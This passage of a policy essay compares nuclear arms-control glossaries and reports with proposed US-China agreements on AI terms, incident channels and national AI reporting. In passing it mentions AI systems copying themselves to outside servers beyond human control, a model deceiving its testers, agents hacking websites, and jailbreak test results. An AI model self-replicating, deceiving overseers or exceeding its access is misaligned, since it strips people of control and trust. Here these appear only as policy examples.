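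Countryman judges that, overall, the process had "notable, if not spectacular" results in its first few years and "virtually no visible accomplishments" recently. He still called it the handiest tool for repairing arms control in 2025. Maitre thinks that keeping the group together and talking is itself a confidence-building measure, and one of the officials whom Hoell and Persbo interviewed called it "a tremendous achievement" in the circumstances. These judgements are compatible, because a channel can be worth keeping open even if it produces very little, but that is a weaker claim than the one about small steps.

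### Why the order of events proves little

The P5 raised doctrine and definitions at the same meeting in London in 2009, so the doctrine talks did not grow out of the glossary. Both came from a decision to start talking, at a time when relations were unusually good. The order in which the glossary, the doctrine talks and the leaders' statement appeared therefore doesn't show that each led to the next.

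Those relations probably also explain most of what came later. When the five were on better terms, they held conferences, finished documents and signed joint statements, and when relations soured, they did less of everything. The projects would therefore tend to succeed and fail together even if none influenced the others. China's build-up came after the glossary, but nobody thinks the glossary caused it, and China's stated reason, the fear of a first strike, is unrelated. The meetings under British chairmanship can also be explained without the glossary, since it was Britain's turn to chair and a Review Conference was coming.

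The second glossary is the only clear case of one step leading to the next. The same working group, still led by China, went on to define terms for inspecting warheads. Even then, the first glossary led only to more definitions. The verification terms probably also draw on British, Norwegian and American research on dismantling warheads, which Britain and the United States had described to the other three P5 states in 2012.

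The predicted larger steps, such as figures and counting rules, have not appeared. Bad relations could have prevented them even if the small steps were working as intended. Separating these influences properly would require a second group of nuclear rivals with similar relations and no glossary, and no such group exists.

The argument that small steps lead to larger ones can also deter wary governments from taking them. Hoell and Persbo suspect that some of the five fear a "slippery slope" from informal talks to formal negotiations. A government with that fear will join only if it is confident that the step need not lead any further. The glossary's disclaimer and the loose reporting headings provided that confidence, but they also made it easy for all five to stop there.

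### Definitions that had a job to do

An official from one of the P5 states told Hoell and Persbo that the idea for the glossary came from treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The official argued that agreeing on terms is "nuts and bolts technical work to make disarmament work". That is true, but the two countries did the work in a different order.

The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on strategic weapons in 1969. Their interim agreement of 1972 restricted "heavy" missiles, but the negotiators could not agree on how big a heavy missile was. The United States announced its own definition, and the Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile that counted as heavy under it. The next treaty, signed in 1979 but never ratified, had an agreed definition based on weight. It also came with figures for both sides' forces, which Soviet negotiators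 had previously refused to supply. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added on-site inspections.

The quarrel over the SS-19 supports one argument for the glossary, that a missing definition can do real damage. But the United States and the Soviet Union settled the matter when a limit depended on it. They also made smaller agreements, such as the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. These imposed practical duties, and the two sides reached them while already negotiating limits.

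A treaty's definitions can determine which weapons count towards its limits. New START's protocol, for example, defines a warhead as a "unit of account" for counting towards the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. For missiles, the count is the number of reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads down through the atmosphere) mounted on deployed missiles, so warheads in storage are excluded.

Each later step depended on that rule. Twice a year the two countries exchanged figures for their deployed forces. American or Russian inspectors could then visit a missile base, where their hosts had to tell them how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile. The inspectors picked one missile and could count its reentry vehicles, though the hosts could cover them to hide their design.

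Suppose a country declares one warhead on each of 50 missiles but has secretly mounted three on ten of them. An inspector who picks a missile at random has a 20 per cent chance of finding the fraud. Over five such inspections, if nothing changes at the base, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. This check is possible because the definition establishes what both sides must count, and therefore what makes a declaration false, whereas a government that uses the P5 Glossary's terms loosely breaks no rule.

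The American and Russian rule was also specific to its treaty. Under the 1991 START treaty, the two countries had generally counted a fixed number of warheads for every missile of a given type, however many each one carried, so a missile with one warhead could count as three. They therefore gave "warhead" two different meanings within twenty years, each suited to what the treaty limited and what the inspectors could see. If they had agreed on a general definition beforehand, they would have had to rewrite it at least once.

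The closest all five have come to this is their work on the nuclear test ban. They contributed equipment and staff to a large practice inspection in Jordan in 2014, then planned a workshop on standards for inspectors' radiation measurements. This work is more practical than anything in the glossary or the reports. It grew out of a treaty that had already specified what inspectors would look for, though the treaty has not yet entered into force.

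None of this proves that definitions must wait for a treaty. The Americans and Soviets had arsenals of roughly similar size, and their satellites could count each other's missile silos, so both could see what they would gain from limits. China has fewer weapons than either and has been adding to them. Nor has anyone offered it a treaty that would need defined terms. Countryman found no sign in March 2026 that the Trump administration had made a specific proposal for talks that would include China.

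China wants a treaty on mutual no first use, and the five would work out its definitions while negotiating it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. The two sides disagree about who is holding it up. Countryman wrote in 2025 that China had circulated a paper on the idea without discussing its substance with the other four. Tianjiao Jiang, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, blames the others.

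Jiang also warns that measures to reduce nuclear risks cannot substitute for agreement on mutual vulnerability, in which each side accepts that it cannot escape the other's retaliation. Ford had worried that meetings of the five would let China avoid talks about limiting its arsenal. Both suspect that the other side likes small steps because they delay the larger step their own side wants.

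## Agreeing AI terms with China

The nearest thing to a shared AI vocabulary with China is a pair of glossaries that American and Chinese specialists wrote separately. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security. The dialogue is "Track II", meaning that participants do not represent their governments, and it had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Early on, the participants found that without shared definitions they could not be sure what the other side thought about critical questions (Brookings, 2025).

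Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) cover almost exactly the same 26 headings, from weapons to the chain of decisions in an attack, but each team wrote its own definitions without trying to reconcile them. Because neither team could block an entry, they could include terms that the five nuclear-weapon states avoided. The American list, for example, defines strategic stability as an "impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first. The drawback is that neither team has accepted any of the other's definitions.

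The lists have grown since. In February 2025 the two teams met in Munich, proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans published nine additions in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

No government has endorsed either list, as far as the two institutions report. Brookings warns that none of its definitions is official and that official policy will supersede them. But the Tsinghua group has ties to the Chinese government. Its 14 members include two professors at the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Both teams also borrowed from official texts. The Americans relied on Pentagon directives and the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. The Chinese used the People's Liberation Army's own dictionary, a national standard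 on AI terminology from 2022, and a working paper that China submitted that year to UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. For the life cycle of an AI system, they quoted ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI concepts that Chinese standards officials had cited in a 2021 white paper.

Neither team presents its list as modelled on the P5 Glossary. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of how the five nuclear-weapon states view AI in their command systems, also has a glossary of key terms. The better precedent is the unofficial nuclear glossary of 2008, which came out seven years before the official one. At the same pace, an official AI glossary would appear in about 2031. However, the nuclear scientists, unlike the two AI teams, had agreed on a common text.

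### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese texts on AI generally use *anquan* for both safety and security, rather than the P5 Glossary's separate word for security, *anbao*, so translators have to choose between the two meanings. In *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a Chinese standard translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the translator mostly wrote "safety", although the Chinese original has "security" in its own English title.

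The ambiguity has already caused an argument. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took it as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville disagreed in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), pointing to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released three months after the pledge, with input from ten of the 17 companies. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list.

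Suppose China told other governments that every public chatbot in the country had passed an *anquan* test of 2,000 questions. A foreign official who read this as "safety test" would probably imagine questions about building biological weapons, but a chatbot could have passed mainly by refusing to discuss democracy in Taiwan. A Chinese listener could also misunderstand an American official. If the official praised a company's "AI security" because it guards its models well against thieves, the listener might think he was vouching for how the models behave.

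Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's work instead. This is good evidence that the political filters work, but it does not show that the companies neglect other dangers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. In February 2025 China launched what it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the Chinese name literally translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which puts development first and again uses *anquan* for "safety".

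Colville and Singer can both be right, because Chinese officials pursue both agendas and use the same word for them. Two governments could clear up most of this ambiguity by saying each time whether they mean accidents, misuse, attacks on the model or forbidden political content, and China would give up nothing by doing so.

### Human control

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

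The governments published different accounts of the rest. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints them together. Both include the sentence on human control, but only the American one adds that the leaders agreed to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and develop military AI prudently. In China's April 2026 report to the nuclear treaty's members, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributed all of these commitments to both leaders. This is a modest point in favour of the reports, since China used one to confirm wording that it had left out of its own account 17 months earlier.

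Neither government defined "control" or "decision". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) gives the phrase as "human control, instead of AI", which seems to rule out a machine giving the order by itself but allows a great deal else.

Imagine that State A's warning software reports 200 incoming missiles, recommends a counterstrike and picks the targets. The president has six minutes to decide and no way to check the report, and she approves the strike. State A can say that a human made the decision. It could say the same if she had instead signed an order a year earlier telling the system to launch automatically if the capital was destroyed.

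The two glossaries' definitions of "meaningful human control", which cover weapons in general, show how far apart the readings could be. The Chinese definition requires humans to confirm the system's work at critical points, such as when verifying the target and before the strike, so that the decision does not rely only on the machine's judgment. The president's approval arguably satisfies this. The American definition requires informed, conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the strike is lawful, a properly designed and tested weapon, and trained operators. If the president saw only the software's conclusion, her approval would probably not meet the first two requirements.

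Even these definitions have little authority. The leaders agreed to human control, but the scholars defined "meaningful human control", which Tsinghua CISS notes is not an official military term in China. The Americans took their definition from a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, while the Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

"Controllability" is also easy to misunderstand. In the Chinese list it is a synonym for human control and includes the power to suspend or terminate a system. The American list defines AI controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage how a system decides, and uses a separate term, "governability", for the ability to shut it down. A Chinese engineer could therefore stress that her system is controllable because she can always stop it, and an American might think she means that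 she understands how it works.

The gap is wider still for autonomous weapons. By the American definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. China's 2022 working paper at the UN separates acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, and would prohibit only the unacceptable ones. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

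- it is lethal;
- no human can intervene during the whole mission;
- nobody can stop it once it is activated;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns by itself in ways that exceed human prediction.

On a plain reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. A drone that hunts soldiers on its own would not be banned if its operator could call it back. China could therefore campaign against unacceptable autonomous weapons for years without giving up any that are militarily useful.

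### Loss of control

Li Qiang, a military lawyer in the Tsinghua group, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" (*shikong*) for AI, so he proposed one in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published on 28 December. Under his definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, *or* if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The American entry, probably the one that Brookings added three weeks later, covers only cases where humans cannot direct or oversee the system. It lists deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes.

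Li drew on the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a 2025 Chinese policy document. One passage describes a scenario that Western researchers would recognise, in which an AI system acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control, though in this version the system also becomes self-aware. Another passage uses the same word, *shikong*, for extremists obtaining knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from an AI model, even though the model might be doing exactly what its user asked.

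| Event | American definition | Li's definition and subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| A model tells a terrorist how to make a nerve agent, while its operators can still direct it | No loss of control | Loss of control over weapons knowledge |
| A warehouse robot pursues the wrong goal until staff switch it off a minute later | No loss of control | Loss of control, since it departed from the intended objective |
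| A model copies itself to outside servers and nobody can stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |

A government that had recorded five leaks of weapons knowledge, 40 malfunctions and no escapes could truthfully report zero losses of control if the term covered only escapes, or 45 if it also covered leaks and malfunctions. To look careful, it could use the narrow meaning for itself and the broad one for its rival.

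Translation can also introduce errors. The Chinese passage on weapons warns of what may happen if the knowledge *cannot* be effectively managed. Tsinghua's English text has "Without insufficient management", which literally means the opposite. That mistake is obvious, but it is harder to tell whether the differences between the P5 Glossary's four languages are mistakes.

Li also suggests applying to AI, by analogy, two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" of a particular act requires proof that the state directly ordered it.

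That would be useful for assigning blame, but it would give a government a convenient second meaning of "control". Suppose a state releases software agents to probe an enemy's power grid, and they shut down a hospital that nobody told them to target. Under the test of effective control, the state's lawyers could deny that it controlled the attack, while its diplomats kept assuring other countries that its AI was always under human control.

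### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The nuclear experts could copy much of their text from the IAEA and from treaties between Washington and Moscow. Some AI terms also have existing definitions to draw on. The two teams' definitions of an unmanned system, for example, are nearly identical, down to the phrase "electro-mechanical system". The Americans took theirs from a 2004 document by the US standards institute. For machine learning and neural networks, the Chinese team could quote China's national standard.

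Borrowing works least well for the systems people worry about most. Ten of the 26 headings from 2024 concern robots, drones, swarms and similar platforms. Neither list had an entry for "large language model", "AI agent" or "frontier model" (a model at the leading edge of what AI can do), although ChatGPT had been public for almost two years. China's policy vocabulary is also changing. The Governance Framework dates from September 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an "upgraded" version from a year later.

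The first P5 Glossary took about four years, and a definition of a frontier AI model could become misleading in that time. Suppose, for illustration, that China and the United States began by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. Four years later, a developer could match the original frontier with a sixteenth of the computing, about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the model would fall well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips might have pushed hundreds of ordinary models above it.

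Precise definitions can also produce odd results. The American list defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or make half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For China, with 1.4 billion people, the first threshold is 280 million. An AI-designed disease that permanently harmed 200 million people there but left infrastructure and the environment intact would not qualify. The two governments seem unlikely to negotiate over that number in public.

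The difference between nuclear and AI terms is partly exaggerated, though. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) observed that the P5 Glossary stuck to technical vocabulary. The glossary left out "deterrence" and "strategic stability", even though nuclear strategy was some seventy years old and these terms were not changing every few months. Evidently, a term is not easy to agree on just because it is old.

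### The argument for starting early

This suggests that states should agree on AI terms before their meanings settle. By 2011 the five states had built doctrines, budgets and treaty positions on their own understandings of nuclear terms, so agreeing on a new meaning would have meant changing policy. If there is no established Chinese definition of "loss of control", no ministry in Beijing would have to abandon one to agree on a shared definition. A shared definition would also help most while a term is new, because that is when negotiators are most likely to misunderstand each other.

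The argument seems right about misunderstandings but less convincing about concessions. A government that does not yet know which AI systems it will want may prefer a vague word to a definition that could embarrass it later. It will also push for definitions that favor its own technology. China proposed its test for unacceptable weapons early in that debate, and the test would allow almost every weapon China might build.

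One way around the problem is to agree on definitions that expire. Brookings calls its list a "living document" and added to it twice in its first 17 months, while the P5 took nearly seven years to produce a second nuclear glossary. Unofficial experts can move quickly because nobody holds them to the result. Officials would be slower, but they could date each definition and agree to replace it after a year or two.

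The United States and China now have a forum for settling AI terms, since their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The governments have not yet agreed on its name. In September, Axios reported the American name as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Express Tribune reported the Chinese name as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" would be a poor first entry for a shared glossary, because nobody can point to an example of it or say where it begins.

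Better candidates for shared definitions are terms for components, events or procedures. "Unmanned system", "neural network" and "machine learning" could be defined now, though this would prevent few disputes. "Traceability" is more useful, and the two teams already use it to mean something similar, that people can follow the data and procedures by which a system reached its output. "Stopping" a system is also worth defining now, if the drafters distinguish between ending one task, shutting the system down and cutting off its access to other computers, since an operator may manage the first and fail at the others.

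The two sides first need to split the broader terms into narrower ones. They could replace "human control over nuclear decisions" with separate terms for who confirms a warning, what evidence that person sees besides the software's conclusion, and whether anyone can still cancel the order. "Loss of control" needs at least two terms, one for a system that its operators cannot stop and another for dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people. The two sides should define "frontier model" later, or attach a date to the definition.

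"Transparency" is not ready to be an agreed term, although it appears to be. The American team defines it as the extent to which people can get information about an AI system, from its training data to how its makers decided to deploy it. The Chinese team goes further in one respect by saying that humans should be able to understand and explain how the system works, but it adds that transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests". China could use that condition to withhold a military model's training data, test results and failures while still describing the model as transparent.

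## What a short national AI report could show

Neither China nor the United States publishes a national report on its AI, but both countries already have much of the material for one. Chinese regulators collect this material but don't publish most of it. In the United States, companies hold it and publish a fair amount, partly because California now requires them to.

### What China collects and publishes

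Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can therefore learn how a chatbot did on its *anquan* tests before most people can use it, but the public sees much less. Local authorities announce newly filed services in small batches. Yicai, a Chinese business news site, carried notices of three in Shanghai in June 2026, two in Beijing in July and two more in Shanghai in September. A foreign reader learns from such notices that a service has completed its filing, but not how it did on the tests.

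China's incident rules work in a similar way. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. These reports go to Chinese authorities rather than the public. The rules also cover networks, not AI as such. If an AI agent broke into a bank, the bank might have to report it, but a company whose model deceived its testers in a laboratory probably would not have to report that.

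Some Chinese developers disclose more than the government does. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing risks from the most advanced models. The laboratory also tested a range of models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* on its R1 model, which included a safety evaluation and gave the number and type of chips used for training. Both disclosures were voluntary, and not all other Chinese companies have made similar ones.

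China also takes part in international work on AI risk. A Chinese nominee sat on the advisory panel of the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, and the Chinese company Zhipu joined voluntary safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Other governments learn very little about Chinese models from a signed declaration, but the signature makes it harder to argue that China avoids the subject.

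### What the United States discloses

The closest American equivalent to China's filing rules is a California law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model. Developers covered by the law have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if it puts lives in imminent danger. Companies may black out trade secrets in what they publish, and incident reports are confidential. From 2027 the office is to publish an anonymised summary of those reports each year.

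Leading American developers were publishing long safety documents with their models before the law required them to. They have also admitted to embarrassing incidents. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The American public knows more about its country's most advanced models than the Chinese public knows about China's, but the Chinese government probably has a stronger legal right to such information than the US government does. Beijing could therefore fill in a national reporting form by asking its own regulators, while Washington would have to ask the companies or the state of California.

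### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and took the subject up again in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the September dialogue, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry described it as the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, but the ministry said almost nothing about its content. Bessent gave more detail, describing plans for an emergency hotline and naming runaway AI agents as one of the main risks on which the two sides wanted a common understanding, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) ("China and the US to resume AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen").

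Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House described the outcome in similar terms but claimed that both leaders had accepted the name "super intelligence". Both governments expected the next exchange by November.

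Neither statement defined "incident". The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff the line on each side. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

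The gaps were apparently due in part to a lack of time. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the September schedule had been very tight and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss") lists some of these problems. The two sides needed to agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if one side failed to report. Notably, this list is the closest thing to a specification published about the channel and it came from a Chinese source, but it is a commentary and does not commit Beijing to anything.

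In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the United States expected each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A government could share such practices by explaining how it tests models, without disclosing any results.

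The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His account is so far the only public evidence of this agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included it. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which is a proposal by one leader and does not mention the military.

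It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was not a session of the dialogue, and a Caixin column on 24 November still described the session as due that month. United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government is known to have published an account of it since. If it was postponed, the leaders would have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they were expected to meet, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

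### Why a notice is not a report

Governments use the channel to send notices about particular events, while a periodic report is due on a set date regardless. China already does both in the nuclear field. It notified other countries before its missile test in 2024, and it writes reports for the treaty's review conferences.

Notices are for emergencies, when a report published months later would come too late. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power utility at two in the morning, and Chinese officials have to decide quickly whether this is an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not. A call within an hour might help if the person who answers knows who is calling and has some reason to believe them.

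But a government can learn little from notices about what is normal. If Beijing hears about three American incidents in a year, it doesn't know whether they came from five large models or fifty, or whether the companies test for such behaviour at all.

Silence is also hard to interpret. If China sends no notices during 2027, an American official cannot tell whether nothing went wrong, whether China did not count what went wrong as an incident, or whether somebody decided not to call. In a yearly report with a line for serious incidents, China would state the number in writing, even if it was zero. China would suffer some harm if evidence later showed that the zero was false, which gives it a weak incentive to be honest that a channel without a report does not provide.

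Notices and a report would work better together. Yuyuan Tantian argued that without notices there will be no record of cases, and without a record nobody will understand how the risks develop. A report is an obvious place to keep that record, and it could also name the office that answers the phone.

### A form with six fields

The form below is an invented example. No government has proposed it, and State A and its figures are imaginary. The first version of each answer follows the general style of the nuclear treaty reports, and the second gives dates, units and thresholds.

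| Field | General answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | State A attaches great importance to safe and controllable AI. | Since 1 March 2026, developers must give the regulator their test results before releasing any civilian model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. |
| Responsible body | The relevant departments supervise AI in accordance with the law. | The Office for Advanced Models, with 140 staff. Its duty desk has answered foreign calls at all hours since 1 June 2026. |
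| Models above a stated size | Developers have released a number of advanced models. | Nine civilian models above 10²⁵ calculations on 31 December 2026, up from five a year earlier. Anyone can download four of them. |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Models undergo strict assessment before release. | Developers tested seven of the nine for help with biological weapons, using a named test. Two scored above human experts. |
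| Serious incidents | State A has a sound system for emergencies. | Three in 2026. An incident counts if it kills someone, causes more than $10 million in damage, or leaves a model outside its developer's control for over an hour. |
| Computing capacity | Capacity has grown steadily. | 2,400 megawatts in civilian AI data centres of 10 megawatts or more on 31 December 2026, excluding capacity rented abroad. |

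All the general answers could be true, and State A could print them again next year without changing a word.

The specific answer on **policy** states what companies must do and from when. Any lawyer can check that the rule exists. Enforcement is harder to check, although employees and foreign companies operating in State A would have some idea of it. The answer also discloses that military models are exempt, which the general answer omits.

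Another government can check the answer on the **responsible body** by phoning it. If an American diplomat calls at three in the morning and nobody answers, State A's report is wrong. This is probably the easiest answer for any government to give, and it would fill one of the gaps that EconoTimes found in the channel.

The field for **models above a stated size** gives the scale of what State A is doing and how fast it is growing. Outsiders can check part of the answer for the four downloadable models, because a common rule of thumb estimates the computing used in training:

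calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learned from. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone who downloads the model can confirm the number of parameters but has to rely on the company for the number of tokens.

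The result also shows that a computing threshold can miss important models. V3 was the basis for R1, which set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025, but it used only a third of the computing needed to appear on State A's list. A lower threshold would include such models, along with many that nobody worries about.

The report shows that two models were never tested for **dangerous capabilities** and that two others had worrying scores. A foreign laboratory could repeat the test on the downloadable models. Dangerous answers would confirm that a model had the capability, but a lack of them might only mean that the laboratory had asked badly. For the five models that nobody can download, outsiders could at best question the public version through its filters, so only the developer and the regulator could properly check the score.

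As with "loss of control", the **incident** count would mean little unless the report defined the term. Foreign victims could check some entries. If State A's agents had broken into a hospital abroad, the hospital might know, and its government could check whether the report included the case. But hardly anyone outside the developer would know if a model had escaped its controls for two hours inside the company's own network.

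Reporting **computing capacity** in megawatts makes the figure partly checkable. Analysts can estimate the megawatts from satellite photographs of data centres, their cooling equipment and their power supply, but they can't see which chips are inside or what the chips are doing. If State A replaced its chips with ones that did twice as much work for the same electricity, its capacity would double while the reported figure stayed at 2,400.

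### Forms that already exist

Parts of State A's specific answers resemble things companies or governments already do, even if the answers may look unrealistically ambitious. SB 53, for example, sets a threshold as a number of calculations and a deadline in days, and it legally defines a critical incident.

The closest existing form is a voluntary reporting framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, launched it in February 2025 for the Hiroshima process, the G7's initiative on advanced AI. Companies answer questions under seven headings, such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. By that April, twenty organisations had reported, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. No Chinese company was among them, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the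 OECD.

The Hiroshima framework shows that competitors will answer the same questions in public, but their answers mostly describe policies and methods rather than give numbers. A company can explain at length how it tests for biological risks without reporting a score. The OECD does not verify the answers. The framework therefore shares the main weakness of the nuclear reports, though its questions are more specific than the headings in those reports.

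It also collects answers from companies, whereas a national report would come from a government. China could use the questions without joining anything. If Beijing and Washington each chose ten and published their answers side by side, they would avoid months of arguing over a new form.

### How AI differs from the nuclear case

A nuclear-weapon state owns its warheads and knows how many it has, but a government writing about AI mostly depends on companies for its information. Those companies may not have run the tests the government wants to report. They also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because details of their training methods, test results and chip supplies are valuable to competitors.

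National totals conceal individual companies' figures only if the totals cover enough companies. Suppose a report gives five serious incidents for the year, and only two developers are large enough to be included. A developer that had two of the incidents would know that its rival had three. With ten developers, it would learn only the combined total for the other nine. A government with a small industry might therefore have to publish ranges, or get the companies' consent to publish exact figures.

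Of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, open release favours transparency most. Chinese companies have released many of their models for anyone to download and test, whereas no country lets foreigners test its warheads. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of several DeepSeek models. The most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. The center belongs to a government that competes with China, and it chose the tests. But Chinese researchers can check the results by rerunning the tests, and no one can check an estimate of China's warheads that way.

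Outside testing is a limited check on a national report. It happens after release, when nobody can recall the copies of the model. It also doesn't cover military models or those a company keeps for its own use, which could be the most capable.

Computing capacity is the field where China's position most resembles its position on warheads, and Chinese officials would probably be reluctant to publish any figure for it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. A low figure would confirm that the restrictions were working, and a high one would give Washington a reason to tighten them.

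### The arguments about starting with voluntary reports

Supporters of modest steps argue that larger ones are not available, so the realistic choice is between a voluntary report and none. The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" any time soon. He did see an opening for talks, because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead and so has more leeway to approve them.

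Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for regular contact in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. A yearly report would give officials something to talk about when there is no emergency. It would also make them find out which of their own departments has the answers, which may matter as much as what the other side learns. Drafting could start outside government. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts already discuss the dangers of AI.

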